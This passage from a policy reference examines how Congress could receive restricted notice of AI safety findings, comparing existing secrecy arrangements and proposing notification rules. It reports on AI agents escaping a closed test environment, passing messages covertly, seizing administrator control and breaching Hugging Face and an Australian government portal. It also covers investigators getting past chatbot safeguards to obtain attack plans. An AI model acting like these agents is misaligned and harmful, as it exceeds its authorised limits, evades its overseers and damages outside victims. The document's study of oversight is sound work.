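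Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center raised a more basic difficulty in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (2025), her review of Deeks's book. Laws on covert action and war powers assume separate, identifiable actions to report, she wrote, while a military AI system may run all day and contribute to thousands of decisions. She also doubted that members and their staff had the expertise to evaluate what they would receive. She suggested that agencies also publish unclassified summaries, and pointed out that the government has already released parts of secret surveillance court opinions.

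Some of Deeks's proposal would work for findings about private developers. Congress could define the findings it wants to hear about by their potential harm, and require officials to report significant failures without being asked. The requirement for a presidential signature would be harder to apply, because a test result is not a decision that someone authorises.

It would make more sense to require a signature on the government's response to a finding. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, such a rule could have required the commerce secretary to sign a statement of the legal basis and the reasons and send it to the relevant committees. That statement would have answered several questions that five senators were still asking in August.

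Congress would also have less direct power over a private developer. Deeks suggested that Congress could withhold money for a military system until it became accurate enough. A company that earns most of its income from private customers can ignore that threat, so Congress would need to pass a law to regulate it.

### Security and its critics

The case for treating AI findings as national security secrets is fairly strong for attack methods and weapons. Intelligence agencies know how to store such material and can judge what a foreign government would do with it. Developers may also tell officials more if they expect discretion. Clayton said on the television programme *My View with Lara Trump*, as reported by MeriTalk, that the government needs "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with the companies. A mandatory reporting rule, which he said the task force was considering, would make the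 government less dependent on their goodwill.

In November, the Associated Press quoted critics of this approach. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center said that putting Clayton and Michael in charge framed model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy, and drew attention away from the risks to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what role remained for government testing if companies were also setting up their own evaluations. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make policy.

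Toh infers a little too much from two appointments. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection, is also a vice chair of the task force. Trump said the task force would consult consumers and public interest groups, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). But Stan lists the three subjects of the task force's commissioned risk report as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Privacy and discrimination are not named, though they might be included under the last of these.

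The Associated Press contrasted AI testing with car safety, where federal researchers crash cars into walls and publish the data. The comparison works for test results but not for methods, because a working jailbreak, unlike crash data, can help someone attack a target such as a water plant. The testing centre's publications had been halted, so the public was getting few of the results.

Treating AI findings as security matters can overlook the people affected by them. In two recent incidents, OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users online, and an AI agent sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Officials should protect the users' identities and the name of anyone the tip accused, but there is little other reason to keep either incident from the public. The people affected need to know so that they can complain, sue or correct the record. Congress would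 also want its commerce and judiciary committees to look into such cases, and the Gang of Eight has no seats for either.

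## What other arrangements give legislators confidential findings?

Legislators already receive secrets about weapons, business deals and nuclear technology through channels other than the Gang of Eight. In most of these channels, the information goes to a committee that writes laws or budgets on the subject, and one channel was designed for companies' secrets.

### Secret weapons programmes

The Pentagon's rules for special access programmes are the closest equivalent to the Gang of Eight. These programmes are military projects, such as a new stealth aircraft, with tighter limits on who may know about them than their classification level normally requires. Section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code bars the Pentagon from starting one until 30 days after it notifies the defence committees. Those are the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers, plus the two appropriations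 subcommittees on defence.

The committees have no formal veto during the 30 days, but they decide the Pentagon's budget, so officials have good reason to listen to them. By contrast, a President who reports a covert action to the eight can lawfully begin it an hour later.

The secretary of defence can leave details out of his reports to the six committees if he decides that including them would harm national security. He must then give the missing details, and his justification, to the chair and senior minority member of each committee, at most twelve people in total. They are included for their committee roles rather than as party leaders, and they all help decide what the Pentagon may spend.

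This power covers only the contents of reports, not the notice given before a programme starts, so the other committee members should at least learn that the programme exists. The rule is looser at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear warheads. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, its administrator can skip both the notice and the 30-day wait, and tell only the senior members.

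The Pentagon's duty to send annual reports on these programmes, with the cost and milestones of each, ended on 31 December 2021. But in a neighbouring section of the U.S. Code, Congress has barred the defence secretary from reducing the committees' access to classified programmes that they could see when the defence act for fiscal year 2022 became law.

Outsiders can't really judge how well the restricted reports work, because the programmes are secret. The A-12, a stealth bomber that the Navy developed as a special access programme, is a discouraging example. In April 1990 Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, told Congress that it was in good shape. Weeks later its contractors admitted that they would miss the schedule and exceed the price ceiling, and Cheney cancelled the aircraft in January 1991. A Navy inquiry found that the programme's managers had been too optimistic with their own superiors.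 Telling more legislators might not have helped, since they would have heard the same optimistic story and still needed somebody who could check the figures.

### Company secrets

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of senior officials, chaired by the Treasury secretary, that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. Its cases resemble AI findings more than covert actions do, because they begin with a private company, which usually comes forward voluntarily, and involve both trade secrets and intelligence.

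The public learns almost nothing about cases before the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). CFIUS does not confirm whether a company has filed, and says the promise of strict confidentiality encourages companies to file in good time. But the *Confidentiality* rule in the Code of Federal Regulations lets officials give the same material to Congress or any authorised committee. Under the Code, wrongful disclosure can bring fines and imprisonment.

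The statute behind the rule, the U.S. Code's *Authority to review certain mergers, acquisitions, and takeovers*, lists the members of Congress who can demand a briefing. Like the Gang of Eight, the list includes the four party leaders. It also includes the chairs and senior minority members of the banking and financial services committees, and of the committees that oversee the agency leading the case, but not the leaders of the intelligence committees. If the deal involves critical infrastructure, the senators and representative from the company's home area can also ask for a briefing.

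These members may send cleared staff. They and their staff face the same limits on disclosure as the officials. A committee must also promise confidentiality before it receives commercial information that identifies a company. This suits a developer's secrets much better than anything in covert action law.

The main drawback is that members can demand a briefing only after the government has finished its work on the deal. A full review can take about four months, or longer if the company withdraws and starts again. In the hypothetical water-plant case, legislators might not hear about the flaw until officials had made all the decisions worth questioning.

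Congress also gets an annual report from CFIUS. In 2025 CFIUS received 347 filings and imposed conditions on 25 deals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026). Totals like these can show a trend without identifying a company, as California's planned annual summary of AI incidents is supposed to do.

AI officials can't copy everything CFIUS offers, though. Companies file with CFIUS partly because a cleared deal is fairly safe from later government action, while officials can pursue an unreported one indefinitely. A developer gets no comparable reward for volunteering an embarrassing test result, so confidentiality alone may not persuade it to do so.

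Other laws let committees see company secrets. The U.S. Code's *Confidentiality of information*, part of the law that carries out the chemical weapons treaty, gives a relevant committee access to companies' information if its chair or senior minority member asks in writing. The committee and its staff may not pass the information on unless the law allows it. Letting the senior minority member ask alone is valuable because a chair from the President's party may not want to know. The newer law on American investment abroad, also in the U.S. Code, likewise keeps filings from the public but lets committees see them.

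Even without such a clause, an agency has a weak case for refusing. Covington's *When Congress Seeks Cos. Nonpublic Info From Regulators* (2022) explains that agencies can't use the trade secret exemption in public records law to withhold material from Congress. So if a developer's trade secrets are the only problem, ordinary committees can already receive them. The legal duty to keep them confidential is harder to enforce against members than against staff, because the Constitution protects what a member says in debate.

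### A committee with its own scientists

Congress has once before created a single committee for a dangerous new technology. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy lasted from 1946 to 1977 and had nine members from each chamber. It oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that made nuclear weapons and later licensed private reactors. The 1946 law required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", a phrase Congress used again for the intelligence committees in 1980.

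The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could send bills to both chambers, while most joint committees can only study a subject and report on it. It also gained a large say over the Atomic Energy Commission's spending. It had its own staff, cleared for nuclear secrets, and could hire outside scientists. Members who heard something worrying could ask an expert about it and vote on legislation to address it.

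The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had a mixed record on secrecy. In November 1949 a member, Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado, said on television that American scientists wanted a bomb with a thousand times the effect of the one dropped on Nagasaki. In January 1953 the physicist John Wheeler lost a secret paper about the hydrogen bomb on an overnight train to Washington. The paper came from a history that the committee's staff had compiled and asked him to check. But a far larger leak came from inside the bomb programme, where the scientist Klaus Fuchs passed secrets to the Soviet Union.

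The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's dispute with the Atomic Energy Commission over a reactor near Detroit closely resembles the problem of AI findings. In 1956 the commission's safety advisers warned that they did not know enough to be sure the planned private reactor could run without danger to the public. The commission approved construction anyway. It refused to publish the warning and offered it to the joint committee only in confidence.

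Clinton Anderson, the committee's chairman, was furious. In 1957 Congress required the advisers to review every application for a power reactor and to publish their reports, leaving out only classified material. Anderson could respond with legislation because his committee wrote the law on nuclear power. Eight leaders who heard the same warning in a restricted briefing would have had to find a committee willing to act without being told why.

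The same 1957 law limited what reactor operators would have to pay after an accident. The committee wanted nuclear power to succeed and had pressed the commission to develop it faster. Critics came to think the committee was too close to the industry and could not both promote reactors and properly check their safety. The problem was worse because no other committee had the access or staff to contradict it. Congress split the commission in 1974 to separate safety regulation from promotion, and abolished the joint committee in 1977.

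Ashley Deeks, who also proposed a statute for military AI modeled on the one for covert action, suggested in Just Security that Congress could create a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence. It would have a permanent staff and a subcommittee for national security uses of AI, and could serve as an in-house think tank on the technology and its effects on society.

The permanent staff may be the best part of the idea. Members change committees and lose elections, and an engineer who has read test results for five years will notice things that a newly briefed senator won't. A joint committee would also give officials one obvious place to send a finding, as would the select committee that Senator Hickenlooper proposed.

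Deeks's short description leaves open whether the joint committee could write bills. If it could not, Congress could easily ignore it and perhaps close it, as it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. If it could, developers would know which legislators to lobby. Leaving safety law with the existing committees would reduce that danger, but the joint committee would then again depend on colleagues who had not seen the evidence.

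### Britain's redacted reports

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies, is about as small as the Gang of Eight, but it publishes reports. The Official Secrets Act binds its nine members, who come from both houses of Parliament. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, Parliament appoints them, and they choose their own chair.

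The UK's Intelligence and Security Committee must send each report to the prime minister before Parliament sees it. After consulting the committee, the prime minister can remove anything that would damage the intelligence agencies' work. The published version must state whether anything is missing, and it usually marks the cuts with asterisks. Readers can therefore see where the gaps are and ask about them, which nobody can do with an oral briefing that leaves no public record.

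The prime minister also has much control over when the committee's reports come out. The committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference in October 2019. He did not clear it before the December general election, and it came out only in July 2020. A deadline for the security review would have prevented most of that delay.

Ministers can refuse to give the UK's Intelligence and Security Committee sensitive information, and the committee may normally examine only operations that have finished. In 2018 it ended an inquiry into the mistreatment of detainees early because the government would not let it question the intelligence officers it wanted to hear from. It still published what it had found and explained why it had stopped. It has also complained that its staff belong to the Cabinet Office, part of which it oversees.

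The committee's remit covers the spy agencies, so it would not automatically receive findings from the UK's AI Security Institute, which is part of the science department. But redacted reports, like reports with classified annexes, are a useful way to present AI findings, whichever committee writes them.

### Publishing the conclusion without the method

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published an AI finding in this way in November 2026. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked GAO how people could misuse commercial AI to threaten national security or the economy.

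GAO's investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the spring, using ordinary accounts and without telling the developers. They picked the four American platforms from surveys and web traffic data, according to MeriTalk (2026). They tested two, chosen at random, on a bombing meant to kill many people and the other two on an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm.

All four platforms blocked some of the investigators' attempts, for example by refusing requests or suspending accounts, but the investigators got around these measures with common techniques. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that each platform produced usable attack information in under 12 hours. The information included targets, locations and methods.

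The investigators then checked the plans as far as they safely could. Kevin Walsh, the audit's director, told Cybernews that a bomb squad commander had confirmed the explosive device would detonate (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*). But site visits showed that one plan had misplaced the roads and another had missed high walls around its target, CBS News reported. GAO still judged the plans largely viable.

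This is good evidence that a determined person could defeat the platforms' safeguards last spring, but weaker evidence that the chatbots made an attack more likely to succeed. GAO acknowledged that many of the details were already online but argued that AI had cut weeks or months of planning to hours. However, it had not asked anyone to plan the same attacks with only a search engine. Anthropic raised this objection, and GAO agreed that the comparison would be useful but called it outside the scope of the work, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). With one test per platform, the results can't be used to rank the companies.

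GAO published 61 pages, leaving out the prompts, the methods for defeating the safeguards, the recipes for the attacks and the name of the platform behind each result. Walsh told Cybernews there had been "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release the work.

Releasing the report was probably right, because Hassan could describe the finding to reporters the same day without worrying about what she was allowed to say, and every other legislator could read the same text.

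Withholding the method caused some trouble for the developers. Anthropic said it couldn't verify the findings and asked for more detail so that it could reproduce them and strengthen its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. OpenAI apparently had more information, because it reran the requests behind 325 of ChatGPT's responses on a newer model. It reported that the newer model generally refused more often, but GAO had not checked this. A working method should be kept from the public but shared with the company that has to fix the problem. GAO has not publicly explained how much detail it gave each developer.

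It is harder to judge whether GAO should have hidden which platform did what. There were too few tests to rank the platforms fairly, so a headline naming the "worst" chatbot would have been misleading. But without the names, legislators can't tell which company to question about which failure. GAO often writes a restricted version of a sensitive report for Congress, and it could have used one here to give the names to the relevant committees. No such version of this report is publicly known.

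GAO is also slow. It began the audit in December 2025 and released the results eleven months later. By then, all four companies said they had improved their products. When Representative August Pfluger asked for a separate study of how terrorists use AI, GAO accepted but said it was waiting for staff to finish other work (MeriTalk's *Rep. Pfluger Warns of AI Threat, Seeks GAO Probe*). GAO has relevant expertise, as its technical assessment *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) suggests, but too few people to test every new model.

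An investigator with an ordinary account also can't test a model that isn't on sale. GAO's covert tests are a good check on what companies say about their public products, but Congress would need another way to learn about unreleased ones.

### When the public half disappears

Separating the conclusion from the method works only if someone keeps publishing the conclusion. Defense News reported that the Pentagon's operational test office, which checks whether new weapons work, removed all its public reports from its website in 2026. The law requires the office to post the annual reports it sends to Congress. Readers now need a Defense Department identity card to open the reports, including those that had been public for years.

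A defence official said foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. The risk is real, because software can now combine thousands of individually harmless details that no human analyst would have had time to connect. That would justify writing future reports more carefully, but it is a much weaker reason to hide old ones, since any serious adversary could have copied them long ago.

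The office had already lost about 74% of its staff and nearly 80% of its budget after an order from Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, in May 2025. Those losses make it easier to believe critics who think the department wants less scrutiny. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, demanded an explanation by 26 August.

Congress may still receive its own copies, but it has lost the help of outside analysts who read the public ones and told members what to ask.

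Something similar happened to an AI study under the previous administration. In October 2024, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems in an exercise run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's standards agency. The agency never published the report. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. The agency declined to comment, so this explanation rests on unnamed sources. If they are right, officials suppressed the report before anyone ordered them to, and legislators who didn't know about the study could hardly request it.

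The table compares these arrangements with the Gang of Eight. The entries for the joint AI committee are mostly blank because Deeks described it only in outline.

| Arrangement | Who receives the secret | Expert help | Power to act | Protection of company secrets | Public output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gang of Eight | 8 members | Usually none | Weak unless the eight can tell colleagues | No specific rule | None |
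| Special access programmes, restricted reports | Up to 12 senior members of the defence committees | Depends on which staff the Pentagon admits | Strong, through the budget | No specific rule in section 119 | None |
| Foreign investment reviews | Party leaders, leaders of relevant committees, and committees that promise confidentiality | Cleared staff | Hearings and new laws, usually after the review | Strong, with legal penalties | Annual totals |
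| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1946–1977 | 18 members | Its own cleared staff and outside scientists | Very strong, since it wrote the law | Closed sessions and classified files | Hearings and reports without the secrets |
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | 9 members | A small staff | Recommendations only | Official Secrets Act, but no specific rule | Redacted reports |
| GAO's covert AI tests | No legislator is known to have received the methods | GAO's investigators and outside experts | None itself, but committees can use the results | Results not matched to named platforms | The conclusion, without the methods |
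| Proposed Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence | Not specified | Permanent staff | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

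## What would a restricted notification rule for AI findings have to say?

Congress may soon have to write such a rule. MeriTalk reported that President Trump's Super Intelligence Force is considering mandatory incident reporting and has until about the start of February 2027 to send him its recommendations. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting. Most proposals send the reports to an executive agency. If a rule only added the words "and to Congress", the President's lawyers would decide the details.

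### What triggers a report

The duty to report a covert action starts when the President approves it. An AI finding has no equivalent approval, so the law would have to describe the events that trigger that duty.

Congress could borrow a definition from voluntary federal guidance published on 16 October. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The definition covers much more than hacking. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives unauthorised financial transactions as an example.

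But this definition would miss the invented water-plant case, because the testers asked for the attack code. A second trigger could cover dangerous capabilities, even if nothing has gone wrong. A House bill introduced in June would make developers report such capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, shows how easily a definition can go wrong. It would give companies 15 days to report an incident to the Department of Homeland Security, but it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and systems that the company doesn't offer to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test of an unreleased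 model. The bill might not cover the breach that prompted it. Some exemption is sensible because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose, but it should end when the behaviour extends beyond the test.

Near-misses are harder to write a rule for. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) argues that near-misses can reveal what nearly fails repeatedly, while an accident reveals what failed once. That is a good reason to send them to engineers at a testing agency. Legislators could receive just a regular count, because even the actual incidents are numerous. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that four developers disclosed roughly 30 between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. The article, written by a security company's co-founder, estimates the true total at over 80.

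The deadline also needs a starting point. An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip in July, the company detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. A deadline that runs from detection would not cover the first two months, but one that runs from the event would penalise companies for failing to report things they didn't know about. Detection is the fairer starting point, provided the company must also state when the event happened. Legislators could then see how much of the delay came before detection and how much came after.

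Seventy-two hours is probably long enough for a first report. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had delayed reporting the Medicare breach to establish more facts. He said it had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information" (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). By then, live monitoring had let the company alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Early reports will contain mistakes, so the law shouldn't punish a company for correcting one.

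### Who restricts it, and who hears it

The President can weigh diplomatic and military consequences that a testing agency can't see, but he may also be deciding who learns that his own AI policy has failed.

The testing agency understands the technical danger better. At present this would be CAISSI. According to AP, its staff now report to the White House, so its decision might not differ much from the President's.

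The recipients could instead decide whether to restrict notification, as the House intelligence committee proposed for covert action in 2009. They have the least reason to hide a finding from their colleagues, but they can't judge how secret it should be until they have read it. A sensible rule would let the agency impose a short restriction and let the recipients decide whether to extend it. The sponsors of the 1980 law expected the eight to play a similar role, but this rule would write that role into the statute.

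The rule would have to say which members of Congress are told, and Congress has spread the subject over many committees. The Kill Switch Act went to House Homeland Security. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that a bill for mandatory reviews by the National Security Agency went to House Energy and Commerce and to House Intelligence. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reports that a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee on disaster management is investigating the Hugging Face breach. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, isn't a member of the Gang of Eight.

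Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House chairs are lobbying against a select committee on AI to protect their jurisdictions. A new House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen members, plans to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. It could be a source of informed questions, but a caucus can't issue subpoenas or send a bill to the floor.

The simplest solution is to add the chairs and senior minority members of the commerce, homeland security and armed services committees in both chambers to the Gang of Eight. That makes 20 legislators, normally ten from each party. The committee leaders could write a bill, and the party leaders could get it to a vote.

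### Advisers and records

The law could leave staff attendance to the executive, let each member bring an aide, or create a small permanent team. Personal aides would add twenty readers, many without technical training. A team of eight engineers and security specialists, two chosen by each party in each chamber, would expose the findings to fewer people and give the minority party its own advisers. The team would need clearances before the first incident, because a background investigation can take longer than fixing the problem. Many suitable people will have worked for an AI developer, so they should have to sell any developer shares and disclose past employment.

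If each person has a 1% chance of leaking, as in the earlier invented example, telling these 28 people creates a 24.5% chance of a leak when nobody else knows, compared with 7.7% for telling only the eight. When 200 engineers and officials already know, the overall chance of a leak is 89.9% with the 28 and 87.6% with the eight.

Written notices should give the dates, what the model did, who was affected, what evidence the company kept and what nobody has examined. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to review only the events of 7 to 13 July in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's agents had been misusing the same internal software since May. In a letter quoted in Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026), Representative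 Greg Casar complained that the investigators had only "six days of supervised access". An outside review is much better than none, but readers of a notice need to know who set the review's limits.

The agency should also record members' questions and objections, and let each member check the record. Anyone who later claimed that a member's silence meant support would then have to produce that record.

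### When access widens, and what members may do

Instead of a 180-day review with unlimited renewals, the rule could make the restriction expire by default on a set date unless someone justifies keeping it. Thirty days would suit many software flaws, and the restriction could end earlier if the company fixes the flaw or the finding becomes public. Under the earlier sorting of findings by harm, dangerous biological detail and working attack methods could stay secret while the full committees received the conclusion.

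Extending the restriction should require a majority of the recipients from each party, so that neither party could hide a finding by itself. A party that wanted to embarrass the President might be too quick to refuse an extension and force wider disclosure. The damage should be modest if the finding then goes only to a closed committee session and the attack method stays out of the papers.

The rule would need to list what recipients may do without the agency's permission. At a minimum, they should be able to discuss the finding with one another, send the company written questions, request an audit and ask their committees for a closed hearing. Publishing the conclusion is a bigger step, and could follow a procedure like the one the Senate intelligence committee already has for classified material, under which the committee can vote for release, the President can object and the full Senate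 can decide.

A public notice that a report exists would let reporters and other legislators know there was something to ask about. It might disclose only that the testing centre received a report on 8 July about an agent gaining unauthorised access, and that the restriction ends on 9 August. But there are few frontier developers, so people would guess which one was involved, and they would sometimes guess wrong.

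### Leaks and company secrets

If details leak, the Justice Department has the strongest powers to investigate, but it works for the President, whom the recipients are supposed to check. The House and Senate ethics committees are independent of him, but they may go easy on colleagues and can't search agency or company records.

A workable compromise would start with a log of everyone who opened the file, including the company's employees. Prosecutors who wanted a legislator's or aide's phone records would need a judge's approval and some evidence beyond the person's having recently read the file. Recent access was the main reason most of the staff came under suspicion in the 2017 investigations. Prosecutors would also have to tell the lawyers for the person's chamber. The executive branch shouldn't be able to suspend briefings during an investigation, because an official could then stop them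 by leaking something himself.

Companies have a different reason to worry about candid reports, which Hoefer points out are valuable to "a plaintiff, regulator, or prosecutor" who wants to establish what the company knew and when. Full immunity would go too far, since a company could protect itself from the consequences of a disaster by reporting it. The law could instead keep the report out of court while leaving the underlying logs and emails open to the usual legal demands.

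The rule should also stop officials from using reports as leverage in unrelated disputes. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official designing the federal reporting process, has vowed to use export controls and other tools against AI companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Such a threat may produce more reports, but it will also encourage lawyers to remove the useful parts.

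To protect trade secrets, Congress could copy the foreign investment rules, which let committees see company information if they promise confidentiality. The company could mark what it considers secret, but a dispute over the markings shouldn't delay the notice. Recipients and their advisers should stop trading shares in AI developers and their main suppliers. The trading restriction is becoming more important because Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October.

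### Two model rules

Both rules in the table were written for this reference, and neither comes from a bill. The direct copy changes covert action law only as much as needed to fit an AI finding. The expiring rule combines the choices above that seem strongest.

| Choice | Direct copy | Expiring rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A significant AI finding that the executive branch possesses | An uninstructed agent enters an outsider's system or gains administrator control of its developer's; a model can seriously help with an infrastructure attack or a mass-casualty weapon |
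| Lesser incidents and near-misses | No duty | Company reports them to the testing centre, which sends Congress a quarterly count |
| Deadline | As soon as possible | Company tells the centre and any victim within 72 hours of detection; the centre tells Congress within 48 hours more |
| Who restricts | The President | The centre for 30 days, then the recipients |
| Who hears | The eight | The 20 legislators |
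| Staff | Whomever the executive admits | Eight permanent advisers |
| Record | The finding and the President's reasons | Dates, evidence, gaps, questions and objections |
| Wider access | Presidential review after 180 days, with unlimited renewals | Automatic after 30 days unless a majority of recipients from each party extends the limit |
| Notice to others | A general description for the other intelligence committee members | A public notice within seven days of the company's report |

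### Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives the dates of the company's own discoveries. By 26 May its agents had used a flaw in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, to reach the internet from a supposedly closed environment. Around then an internal team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents using Artifactory to pass messages and move around the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

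On 5 July staff found that somebody had gained administrator control of Artifactory. They took it offline, made some repairs and resumed the cyber tests on 7 July. Agents got out again the next day through a different flaw, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. It had already told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its models on 20 July and announced the link the next day.

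The table shows the latest dates the expiring rule would allow. The direct copy sets no deadline for the company, so its dates are based on the assumption that officials learned of OpenAI's role from the public announcement and that the President told the eight two days later.

| Real event | Who would have known under the direct copy | Who would have known under the expiring rule |
|---|---|---|
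| 26 May: agents reach the internet | Nobody outside OpenAI | The testing centre by about 29 May |
| 27 June: staff let the test continue | Nobody outside OpenAI | The centre by 30 June |
| 5 July: OpenAI finds the administrator-level breach | Nobody outside OpenAI | The centre by 8 July, the 20 legislators by 10 July, and the public, in outline, by 15 July |
| 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | The public, but not who did it | The public, and the centre could compare the two reports |
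| 20–21 July: OpenAI makes the connection and announces it | The public on 21 July, and the eight, in more detail, on 23 July | The public on 21 July, and the 20 legislators, in more detail, by 25 July |
| 9 August | No change | The full committees can read the evidence from the July 5 breach |
| 19 January 2027 | The President must widen access or renew the limit | No change |

The direct copy would have achieved very little here. The eight might have seen details that OpenAI left out of its public account, but they couldn't have learned anything before the executive did. Even in September, the executive may not have had much information. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Senator Chris Van Hollen was still asking OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies what they needed to assess its models.

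The expiring rule would have sent a report to 20 legislators and eight specialists a day before the main intrusion, but that probably wouldn't have prevented it. The people in charge of OpenAI's incident response didn't yet understand the agents' message board, so the first report would have left out the most alarming fact. OpenAI had also restarted its tests before the report was due. Requiring a company to report before it restarts a test would have moved the warning up to 7 July, when the testing centre could still have asked whether restarting was wise.

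The larger benefit would have come afterwards. House members asked OpenAI for its internal logs by 24 August but received only some of them on 31 August, Mother Jones reported. Hawley was still complaining on 9 September that the company had "redacted many important details", according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Under the expiring rule, Hawley, as a member of the Homeland Security Committee, could have asked a month earlier to read the evidence from the 5 July breach.

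### Medicare

On 18 June US time (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into Australia's Medicare statistics portal and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The company's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of old test and training runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which drew on documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

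OpenAI told the Australian government about a flaw in a portal on 10 September by emailing an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, and the prime minister told the public later that month (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

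Under a rule copied directly from covert action law, the Gang of Eight would have heard about the break-in only if American officials had known. The published timeline doesn't show whether or when OpenAI told those officials. If they had known in August, the President would have had a plausible reason to restrict the news to the eight, because an American company's agent had broken into an ally's government website. The eight could then have known for weeks while Australia didn't, because covert action law has no duty to warn victims, and a rule copied from it wouldn't have one either.

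Under the expiring rule, OpenAI would have had to tell both the testing centre and Australia by 15 August, 26 days before its actual email. The 20 legislators would have known by 17 August, and a public notice that named neither the company nor the country would have appeared by 22 August. If Australian staff had again needed five days to close the portal, they would have finished on 20 August, only two days before the deadline for the public notice. The centre should therefore be able to postpone a public notice briefly while a victim fixes the flaw. The restriction would have ended on 16 September unless the recipients extended it.

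Neither rule would have shortened the 55 days between the intrusion and 12 August. Kwon accepted that the breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI hadn't reported it. Notification law depends on companies looking for problems, and only a separate duty to monitor their agents would shorten that first delay.

The case also shows that it matters who receives the warning. A notice to a public inbox would technically satisfy a duty to tell the victim. The law should require the company to reach a named security officer, or the country's cyber agency, and get an acknowledgement.

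### How the rules could fail

The most likely failure of the direct copy is that companies don't tell the executive branch about an incident, so Congress learns of it from the news even though everyone has obeyed the rule. A long gap between the date a company detected an incident and the date the Gang of Eight heard about it would be a sign of this failure. Someone would have to collect the detection dates, which the direct copy doesn't require.

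Restricted notice, meant as an exception, could also become routine if the President limited most notices to the eight and renewed most of those limits after 180 days. Another warning sign would be officials answering criticism by saying that Congress had been briefed when no committee had held even a closed hearing.

Companies could evade the expiring rule by describing serious incidents as minor ones. OpenAI's staff underestimated the June alert in good faith, but a company under commercial pressure might understate an incident deliberately. Congress should be suspicious if victims, outside researchers or whistleblowers keep finding incidents that the developer had filed as near-misses. The Government Accountability Office could audit a random sample of the minor reports each year.

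The White House could press the testing centre to delay a report. If companies sent the auditors a dated receipt for each report they filed, the auditors could detect the delay by comparing the receipts with the notices to Congress. Officials might also split one flaw into several reports to get another 30 days each time, which would be visible as a series of restricted notices about the same model.

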